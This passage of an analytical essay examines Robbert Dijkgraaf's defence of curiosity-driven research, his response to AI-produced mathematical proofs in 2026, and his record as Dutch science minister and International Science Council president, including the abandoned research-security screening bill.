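5. A society that wants the largest practical returns should therefore let some of its scientists follow their curiosity.

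Superconductivity is one of the best examples in Dijkgraaf's talk of research whose uses no one could have predicted at the time. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes of Leiden found that very cold mercury conducts electricity without resistance. Superconducting magnets are now used in hospital scanners and in the particle accelerator used to discover the Higgs boson, and some quantum computers rely on superconducting circuits.

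Another example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Weaker gravity and the satellites' speed together make clocks on navigation satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground. Light travels about 11 kilometres in that time, hence Dijkgraaf's statement that GPS would drift by about 7 miles a day without Einstein. But engineers would have noticed a steady drift and could have measured and corrected it. Relativity explains the correction and predicted its size, but GPS might well exist without the theory.

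The talk also includes an alleged exchange from 1850 in which William Gladstone, as Chancellor of the Exchequer, asked Michael Faraday about the practical value of electricity, and Faraday replied, "One day, Sir, you may tax it." Gladstone did not become chancellor until 1852, so the story is at best misdated. Faraday's experiments did lead to generators and motors, and by 1882 Thomas Edison was selling electric light in Manhattan.

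All these examples were chosen after the research had proved useful, which is a serious weakness. Suppose a project costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and is worth *B* if it succeeds. Funding such projects pays if *pB* is greater than *c*. If a success is worth 1,000 times the cost, a success rate of one in 500 returns twice the money, while one in 2,000 loses half of it. Stories about superconductivity show that *B* can be enormous, but they can't be used to estimate *p* because nobody tells stories about the projects that led nowhere.

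Flexner admitted that his policy would waste "some precious dollars" and free some harmless cranks. Dijkgraaf likewise places curiosity-driven research in a "long tail" of high risk and high reward. Both are open about the risk, so the argument for funding such research needs figures on its return. The talk gives one, that quantum mechanics accounts for 30 percent of GDP. That figure includes everything that uses quantum mechanics, including the work of the engineers and companies that turned it into products, so it doesn't measure the return on the original research.

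Another objection is to premise 2. Daniel Sarewitz, an American scholar of science policy, argued in "Saving Science" (*The New Atlantis*, 2016) that the free play of curious minds is a myth scientists tell about themselves. He said that much of the research behind computers, jet aircraft and the internet was driven by the American armed forces, a customer that needed devices to work. He also thought that science without such a practical test drifts into unreliable results that nobody uses.

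The Institute's computer fits his account rather well. John von Neumann, one of the Institute's first professors, built it there from 1946, and Dijkgraaf likes to quote his remark that he was thinking about something much more important than bombs, namely computers. But the army, the navy and the Atomic Energy Commission helped pay for the machine, and it ran calculations for the hydrogen bomb. Supporters of Flexner's view can answer that von Neumann drew on Alan Turing, who had imagined a universal computing machine in 1936 to settle a question in pure logic. The computer depended on both Turing's work and military money, and it is hard to see how to divide the credit between them.

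### Steam engines and alchemy

Dijkgraaf conceded much of this second objection, without mentioning Sarewitz, in a 2021 essay for Quanta Magazine, *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge*. He started from a complaint by the AI researcher Ali Rahimi and others that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, is like alchemy, a set of tricks without a theory. LeCun had replied that many sciences went through a similar early period of trial and error, and Dijkgraaf largely agreed. Flexner had described knowledge as flowing from ideas to applications, and Dijkgraaf now argued that it can also flow the other way.

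His main example is thermodynamics. Engineers built and improved steam engines for over a century before Sadi Carnot asked in 1824 how much work any engine could get out of heat. The limit is a law of nature and doesn't depend on the engine's design. An engine that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and gives off the remainder at a lower temperature T₂, both measured from absolute zero, can turn at most 1 − T₂/T₁ of the heat into work. Between boiling water and a room at 20 °C, the limit is 1 − 293/373, or 21 percent. The same reasoning led to the concept of entropy, which physicists now apply to everything from chemical reactions to black holes.

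In the essay, Dijkgraaf gave alchemy some credit as a useful and perhaps necessary forerunner of chemistry. But he also recalled that alchemists promised too much, and that people once arranged their lives around astrological predictions. He saw the same magical thinking in modern society's trust in algorithms without questioning their logic or ethics. He also feared that science could become a black box if researchers in every field left the analysis to programs they could not follow. He hoped that consolidation would follow the tinkering, as it had before.

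The essay makes Flexner's conclusion harder to defend, because if great ideas can come out of practical work, a minister with a limited budget may as well pay for practical work. Dijkgraaf presents tinkering as a kind of play, which would make it a form of curiosity too, but James Watt improved the steam engine to sell it. The stronger defence is that building steam engines was not enough to produce the laws of thermodynamics. Somebody had to care about the general question, and a funder who pays only for better engines has no reason to employ that person.

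Another of his examples was the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which nobody wrote down until people had been sailing ships for millennia. In 2021 Dijkgraaf could still call the central question about them, whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds in a finite time, an unsolved million-dollar problem. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof for a fluid with no outside force, which Terence Tao discussed in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). A technology that nobody fully understands had settled a fundamental question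 in mathematics, a more literal case of knowledge flowing uphill than Dijkgraaf had suggested.

### Mathematics by helicopter

In October 2026 OpenAI put solutions to about 700 more problems online. In NPO Radio 1's *Robbert Dijkgraaf over wiskundige AI-doorbraak*, Dijkgraaf called this perhaps the most historic event in mathematics so far and said the results were at a level that until recently earned a Fields Medal. He described a mathematician who woke up the next day to find that everything he had planned for the coming years was done, and who had tears in his eyes. Dijkgraaf compared it to being told the last line of a thriller, that the butler did it, which takes away the pleasure of reading. He has tried AI on his own mathematical problems a few times and told Mare that he was impressed.

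His objections to AI are partly about credit and ownership. He told NPO Radio 1 that AI is "a very bad colleague" because it absorbs everyone's work and gives no one credit. In his view, powerful scientific instruments have mostly been a kind of public property, but one or two technology companies control AI. Those companies could keep the best version for themselves and use it to solve everything, leaving other researchers with nothing.

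In Vox magazine's *Wiskunde op zijn kop door AI* (2026) he added that AI can be an unreliable partner, since scientists cannot see how it reaches an answer or whether it takes the ideas they discuss with it. He also warned other disciplines that they would be next. So many papers, grant applications and conference contributions written by AI are already arriving that nobody has time to check them. Yet he expects breakthroughs, for example in fusion reactor design and in weather and climate models.

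The training of young researchers worries him most. Students can set a group of AI agents to work on a problem, but it is unclear how they will learn to understand what the agents are doing or judge their answers. The mathematician Piet Lammers of the Sorbonne told Vox magazine that he is taking on no new doctoral students for now, despite a new European grant of 1.4 million euros, because he does not know whether they have a future. But Jeroen Zuiddam, of the Amsterdam research centre QuSoft, thinks the world may need more mathematicians if AI makes mathematics easier to apply.

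The way Walter van Suijlekom of Radboud University works gives Zuiddam some support. *AI en wiskunde* (Baijens, 2026) describes how he had AI search parts of the literature he did not know well, and it returned combinations of results that together formed an argument. He still had to check these arguments and often found shortcuts in them. Checking them takes the judgement Dijkgraaf fears students will no longer acquire.

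In the Mare interview of November 2026, Dijkgraaf asks what mathematics is for if machines solve its problems. He compares mathematicians to climbers, who can compete to reach the summit fastest without an oxygen mask, though a helicopter will always be faster. He says the point is the views on the way and at the top, not speed, and that people miss those views if they leave the search to an algorithm. He suggests that mathematicians have perhaps defined themselves too much by the problems they solve and too little by their overview of the mountains.

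This explains why someone would still want to climb, but not why taxpayers should pay for the expedition. An engineer who simply needs a theorem is better off in the helicopter. Brune and van Erven (2026) give a more practical answer in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft vision for the Netherlands. They follow Tao, who holds that proofs were once scarce and are now abundant. In their view, solving problems was always a stand-in for insight, and people must still explain results, judge their worth and answer for their correctness.

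Dijkgraaf noticed the difficulty himself. Asked by Mare for an example of curiosity that had paid off, he named AI, whose history he traced back to the 1980s. Then he remarked that he was now defending the useless in terms of its use, and that people also simply want to understand the things around them. Some research will prove useful and some will not, and he is content with that. (In 2021 he had used AI as an example of practice running ahead of theory. Both descriptions can be right, since a few researchers stuck with neural networks when they were out of fashion and engineers later made them work without knowing why.)

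The admission matters more in 2026 than it would have in 2017. Flexner argued that society should pay curious people because they find what no one else would. Wherever machines make those discoveries sooner, his argument favours paying for machines. Dijkgraaf had long used the value of understanding for its own sake as a second defence of such research, and he now needs it as his main one.

Dijkgraaf made research without an immediate use the subject of the Huizinga Lecture, an annual lecture in Leiden named after the historian Johan Huizinga, which he was invited to give on 3 December 2026. The organisers' summary, MdNL's *55e Huizingalezing door Robbert Dijkgraaf* (2026), describes the worry that people are outsourcing their thinking as they once outsourced arithmetic. According to the summary, wonder comes before the prompt, and no machine can take it over. Huizinga argued in *Homo Ludens*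 that culture begins in useless play, and Dijkgraaf extends this to science, which he wants to free from the duty to be useful.

The claim about machines is the weakest part. OpenAI's models solved problems that people had posed, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove that a machine could not pose a good question. His evidence on outsourcing is also indirect. He told Mare that people who never have to find their way lose their sense of direction, and he expects something similar to happen to thinking. He fears that people who get an easy answer from AI may not ask a further question or check whether the answer is right. He therefore wants universities to dare to give students more freedom and to encourage them to ask their own questions.

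## Minister and science diplomat: funding, foreign students and research security

Dijkgraaf became Minister of Education, Culture and Science on 10 January 2022 without ever having sat in parliament. This is not unusual in the Netherlands, where ministers cannot also be members of parliament and each coalition party chooses its own ministers. D66, which had come second in the March 2021 election, chose him for Mark Rutte's fourth cabinet. He was responsible for universities, vocational education, science and culture, while a second minister dealt with schools.

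The cabinet fell in July 2023 in a dispute over asylum, so Dijkgraaf had a coalition majority in the lower house for only eighteen months. He stayed on as a caretaker until 2 July 2024. Since then he has stood for D66 in the national elections of 2023 and 2025 and in two Amsterdam elections in 2026, each time in a place on the list meant to attract votes rather than win a seat.

### Grants for researchers and students

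Dijkgraaf had protested against shrinking budgets as president of the KNAW, but as minister he had money to spend. The coalition agreement of December 2021 set aside 5 billion euros over ten years for a research and science fund, and another 700 million a year for higher education and research.

Dijkgraaf put 300 million euros a year of the annual money into starter grants and incentive grants. A starter grant gave a newly appointed assistant professor with a permanent post about 300,000 euros for research of their choice, without a national competition. Competitions waste a lot of work, because if one proposal in five succeeds, researchers write five for every grant. Critics in the universities said the scheme rewarded good timing, since someone appointed a little earlier had the same workload but no claim to a starter grant.

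Dijkgraaf's successor, Eppo Bruins, ended the grants, and the new cabinet took about a billion euros out of the fund. Because the next cabinet could shrink the fund, its ten-year term gave researchers little security. *Plannen kennisveiligheid* (Silvestri, 2026) reports that universities were still pointing to the cuts in November 2026.

Dijkgraaf's main measure for students, the return of the basic grant, has lasted longer. From 2015 most students in higher education had to borrow for their living costs, until he brought back the grant in September 2023. It paid 274.90 euros a month to students living away from home and 110.30 euros to those living with their parents. Students living away from home also received a temporary supplement of 164.30 euros a month in the first year.

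The coalition had reserved 1 billion euros to compensate students who had missed the grant. This came to 29.92 euros for each month of a degree's official length, or 1,436 euros for four years. A student living away from home would have received about 13,200 euros over four years at the new basic rate, so the compensation covered only 11 percent of that student's loss. Student organisations found it derisory. Full compensation would have cost several times the reserved sum.

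### Foreign students and teaching in Dutch

Dutch higher education had about 122,000 foreign students in 2022–23, around 15 percent of all students. Lecture halls were full and student housing was scarce, but universities had few legal means of limiting the numbers, because students from other EU countries have the same right to a place as Dutch students.

Dijkgraaf sent the Balanced Internationalisation Act to the lower house in May 2024. It would have let institutions cap the English-language track of a course while leaving the Dutch track open, and made Dutch the normal language of bachelor's degrees. Institutions could teach up to a third of a course's content in another language, but to teach more they would need the minister's permission after a test. Grounds for permission included a shortage of graduates in a profession and the needs of a region.

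Universities welcomed the caps more than the language test. The KNAW called the test a gross intrusion on institutional autonomy, in criticism printed in the papers of the Eerste Kamer, the upper house. The bill never became law. In Advalvas' *Haatcampagnes, politieke druk en minder vrije wetenschap* (2026), the legal scholar André Nollkaemper, lead author of a KNAW report on academic freedom, said in October 2026 that both the bill and Dijkgraaf's plan to screen researchers were off the table for now.

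### The case for screening

Research security (*kennisveiligheid* in Dutch) means stopping sensitive knowledge from reaching hostile states through academic work. Dijkgraaf had to deal with it within weeks of taking office. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, he asked universities and colleges to end their cooperation with Russia immediately. Later that year he announced that the government would screen researchers and master's students in sensitive fields.

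According to Pascoe (2026), in *Plan to screen students working with "sensitive tech" scrapped*, the Dutch security services warned in 2022 that universities were developing weapons, microchips, software and other technology that attracted spies. The government was most worried about China, Russia and Iran. Many politicians wanted to go further than Dijkgraaf, but a motion to keep Chinese students and researchers out of all sensitive fields failed in September 2022.

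Universities already checked applicants, but they see little more than a CV, references and publications. A security service may know that an applicant's former laboratory works for an army. State screening would also take the decision away from the professor who wants to hire the applicant. A rejected candidate can challenge a minister's formal decision in court more easily than a university's decision to hire someone else.

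### The academy's objections

Dijkgraaf set out the plan in a letter to the lower house in April 2023. The KNAW, his old academy, responded with a position paper advising against any such law. Academic freedom allows scholars to choose, conduct, publish and teach their research without political interference, and the academy argued that a law that could easily keep out a colleague they had chosen would restrict that freedom. It also expected the law to create a false sense of security, since knowledge can leak in ways other than through people who come to the Netherlands. The academy wanted institutions to judge each case themselves and to involve the researchers, who know the dangers of their work best.

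The plan, which initially covered scientists from outside the EU, also faced a legal problem. Dutch courts had already found it discriminatory to exclude Iranians from projects that could involve missile technology, and the ministry concluded that it could not screen by nationality. It therefore had to screen everyone in the sensitive fields, including Dutch applicants, which made the scheme fairer in theory but also much larger.

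The draft that eventually appeared in 2025 shows what this would have meant. KNAW's *Consultatie Wetsvoorstel Screening Kennisveiligheid* (2025) goes through it article by article:

- Officials would look at an applicant's studies, jobs, publications, countries of residence and social and scientific network, as well as risks connected with a partner, parents or children.
- The check would take four weeks, which officials could extend to eight. The clock would stop whenever they asked for more information, with no final deadline.
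- A university could put forward only one candidate per post, and would have to start recruiting again if that person gave up and went elsewhere.
- Students who had passed would need a second screening to become researchers.
- The screening applied to people and not to agreements between institutions.

The academy also found that the procedure was circular. Foreign applicants need a job or a place on a course to get a visa, but they could not have a definite job until they had been screened, and government lawyers had advised against screening them before or during the visa procedure.

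Even a quick and accurate procedure would have turned away many harmless people. Suppose that 10 of 8,000 applicants a year intend to pass on secrets, and that officials catch 8 of them but also refuse 1 percent of the others. They would reject about 80 harmless applicants to stop 8 dangerous ones. That may be worthwhile if each of the 8 could do serious damage, but the academy doubted that screening with such vague criteria would be even this accurate.

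### Why the bill never reached parliament

In an October 2026 interview, *Robbert Dijkgraaf is het nieuwe gezicht van de internationale wetenschap*, Linthorst (2026) put the academy's criticism to Dijkgraaf. Dijkgraaf replied that the bill "was not submitted" because the ministry had listened to critics, including the KNAW.

Criticism slowed Dijkgraaf's work on the screening bill. In October 2023 Van der Woude, a member of parliament for the liberal VVD, asked whether the delay was itself a security risk. Dijkgraaf replied that the institutions had sent extensive comments on which technologies to include, and that he wanted expert advice on which people to screen (Tweede Kamer, 2023). But he shared the concern about security and still wanted the bill as soon as it could be done carefully.

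Dijkgraaf had still not given up the bill on knowledge security screening in spring 2024. An internal memo from May 2024, Ministerie van OCW's *Brief aan Tweede Kamer over voortgang wetsvoorstel screening kennisveiligheid*, records that he had aimed to open a public consultation before the summer, but that this was no longer possible. On 21 May the opposition politician Stultiens (2024) noted in *Motie van het lid Stultiens* that the cabinet intended to submit the bill. Dijkgraaf's critics had delayed the plan, and he ran out of time when he left office six weeks later. Nothing in these documents suggests that they had persuaded him to drop it.

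Bruins published the draft in 2025 and told parliament that he had taken the academy's points into account, but the academy disagreed. The plan failed under Rianne Letschert, who like Dijkgraaf is a D66 minister. In June 2026 she told parliament that the system could not cope with 8,000 screenings a year, that applicants facing long waits might choose other countries, and that the costs would be higher than expected. In her letter of 30 October, Tweede Kamer's *Stand van zaken haalbaarheidsanalyse screening kennisveiligheid* (2026), she repeated that broad screening is not effective, practicable or proportionate.

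Letschert is still studying a narrower version of the idea, with a shorter list of technologies and perhaps covering only researchers, and hopes to report in spring 2027. According to Silvestri, the KNAW and NWO welcomed the narrower scope but still see risks of discrimination and to academic freedom. An alternative is to require institutions to run their own access policy.

On 14 October 2026 the KNAW asked for academic freedom to be written into the constitution. When Advalvas asked about threats from Dutch politics, Nollkaemper named the screening plan first. Two weeks later Dijkgraaf told Linthorst that scientists should decide these matters themselves, because they have the expertise to determine "with surgical precision" what needs protecting. He added that China produced less than 1 percent of the world's science in 1985 and now produces a third, so the Netherlands has an interest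 in keeping access to Chinese research.

### President of the International Science Council

By then, part of Dijkgraaf's job at the ISC was to keep access open. The ISC, formed by the merger of two older councils, is based in Paris. It advises the United Nations, brings scientists together and publishes assessments, such as a 2024 report with the UN Environment Programme on future risks. It cannot order a government to issue a visa or a member to share data, so its influence depends on whether people trust it and find it useful.

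The members of the International Science Council elected Dijkgraaf president-elect, and the general assembly in Oman confirmed the appointment on 30 January 2025. The council's *ISC General Assembly elects new Governing Board members* lists seven other new board members, including Zhu Yongguan of China as vice-president for membership. Dijkgraaf took over as president from the New Zealander Peter Gluckman in October 2026, at a meeting in Beijing with more than a thousand participants from 88 countries and regions. He is to serve for four years while remaining a professor in Amsterdam.

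Chinese Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang received foreign representatives attending the International Science Council meeting and called openness and cooperation the inevitable choice for innovation, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier meets foreign representatives attending International Science Council meeting* (2026). The participants also received a Beijing Science Declaration. 高 and 金 (2026) summarise it in *2026国际科学理事会中期会员大会暨北京科学对话在京开幕*, listing openness, inclusiveness, cooperation, mutual respect, responsible AI and public trust. Their list does not include academic freedom, which Dijkgraaf intends to promote around the world.

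The meeting shows a difficulty in his defence of the ISC's membership. The council includes academies from North and South Korea, Israel and Palestine, Russia and Ukraine, and China and Taiwan. Linthorst asked how this fits with Dijkgraaf's 2022 request to break with Russia. Dijkgraaf replied that this was a political decision by a democratic government, whereas the ISC is simply an association of scientists from all over the world, not of countries or institutions.

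Its formal members, though, are institutions, and some are close to their governments. The president of the China Association for Science and Technology, which won the right to host the meeting for China, is also a vice-chair of the country's top political advisory body.

His practical argument is better. If the ISC expelled every academy whose government did something terrible, he says, it would soon have very few members. Some knowledge is also useful to everyone, whatever they think of one another. British and other foreign scientists study Mount Paektu in North Korea, a volcano that produced one of the largest eruptions in recorded history, and everyone will want information about the next pandemic wherever it begins. This justifies staying in contact with foreign academies even for those who doubt that the academies are independent.

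### The Geophysical Year as a precedent

In *The fight to keep science global*, a January 2026 essay in the American Physical Society's magazine APS News, Dijkgraaf argued that governments increasingly treat scientific cooperation as a threat just when climate change and pandemics make it more necessary. He accepted that some concerns about sensitive knowledge are legitimate and asked scientists to walk a narrow path "between naïveté and paranoia".

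Dijkgraaf's main precedent for science diplomacy is the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. The American physicist Lloyd Berkner suggested it at a dinner party in 1950, and 67 countries took part, including the United States and the Soviet Union. Scientists studied the whole planet and its upper atmosphere, discovered the Van Allen belts of charged particles around the Earth and mapped mid-ocean ridges. In his account, the year also produced the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which reserved the continent for peaceful purposes. He calls such treaties the gold medal of science diplomacy.

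Scientists were only partly responsible for the Antarctic Treaty. Its twelve original signatories had all worked in or around Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year, which certainly helped, but their governments also wanted to avoid a costly contest over a continent with little military value. The People's Republic of China withdrew from the International Geophysical Year in 1957 because Taiwan was taking part, so having both in the International Science Council today is an achievement.

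The precedent is even less helpful for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. Dijkgraaf's examples succeeded because people could separate the shared science from the secret technology. Sputnik and Explorer 1, the satellites he celebrates, went up on rockets derived from missiles, and the Soviet Union and the United States exchanged measurements but kept the rocket designs to themselves. By his own account, Washington encouraged Europeans to cooperate on particle physics at the CERN laboratory while it kept weapons technology separate.

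That is harder in quantum computing, AI or biotechnology, where the method a researcher publishes may be the valuable part. In *Global Science in a Fractured World*, his slides for a May 2026 meeting of European academies in Warsaw, Dijkgraaf (2026) wrote that almost all key technologies have or will have dual-use aspects. He called for "fine surgery, not blunt axe" and proposed a triage that weighs academic values, critical knowledge, and the need for cooperation on basic science and global problems.

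In the January essay he exempted basic research from security concerns altogether. This is hard to reconcile with his case for curiosity-driven research, which rests on the claim that nobody can foresee its uses. Basic research led to the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938, and within seven years that discovery had led to the atomic bomb. If the uses are unforeseeable, nobody can promise that they will be harmless or be expected to achieve surgical precision.

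Basic results are usually published anyway, and turning them into a weapon normally takes a long time and a large industry, so keeping out a foreign doctoral student achieves little. The KNAW made a related point when it asked the ministry to restrict the list to technologies close to application. Experts can judge the uses much better at that stage, though they will still miss some.

### Can scientists judge the risks?

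Researchers can tell whether a technique is secret or already in every textbook, and how much work it would take to turn it into a product. A fixed list captures these differences poorly. The draft bill provided for revising its list every two years, and under chemical technologies it named only micro- and macroreactors, without explaining why.

But a risk also depends on the people involved and on what their governments want, and a physicist has no special knowledge of either. Researchers also have a stake in the outcome, because they need good doctoral students and well-funded partners. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer in the 2023–24 session, one member complained that Dutch institutions were still naive in their contracts with Chinese partners. The member argued that the institutions agreed to own patents and know-how jointly, although in practice the Chinese side could almost always appropriate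 them. This is a politician's claim, but expertise in physics does not prevent that kind of mistake.

Research by the broadcaster NOS, which Pascoe cites, found that hundreds of placements a year fall through because universities consider them too risky. This is evidence that universities take security seriously, but not that they refuse the right people. VU Amsterdam asked the ministry to reconsider the bill, but accepted that screening by an independent government body could be a valuable addition where the risks are demonstrably greatest. In November 2026 the universities asked the government for more clarity about dual-use research, which suggests they were not yet sure exactly where to draw the line.

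In his slides, Dijkgraaf attributes paranoia to governments and naïveté to scientists. If that is accurate, letting scientists decide would remove the paranoia but not the naïveté. In his January essay he proposes a better solution, committees of researchers, university administrators and security officials, which some universities have already set up. Researchers would contribute knowledge of the technology, and security officials knowledge of the threat. He asks in the essay only that scientists not leave the whole decision to others, which is easier to defend than his October remark that they should make it themselves.

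Dijkgraaf has changed his mind about who should decide on individual applicants. As minister he prepared a law that gave the state the last word. In the January essay he criticised screening that treats openness as a weakness, without mentioning that he had once proposed screening himself. He still thinks some knowledge needs protection, and he has not called the break with Russia a mistake. The difference on these points comes mostly from his change of role, since a minister answers to parliament for national security, while the president of the ISC answers to members that include the Russian academy. His response to Letschert's narrower screening would be a good test of how far he has moved, because it is more precisely targeted than anything he proposed but would still leave the decision with the state.
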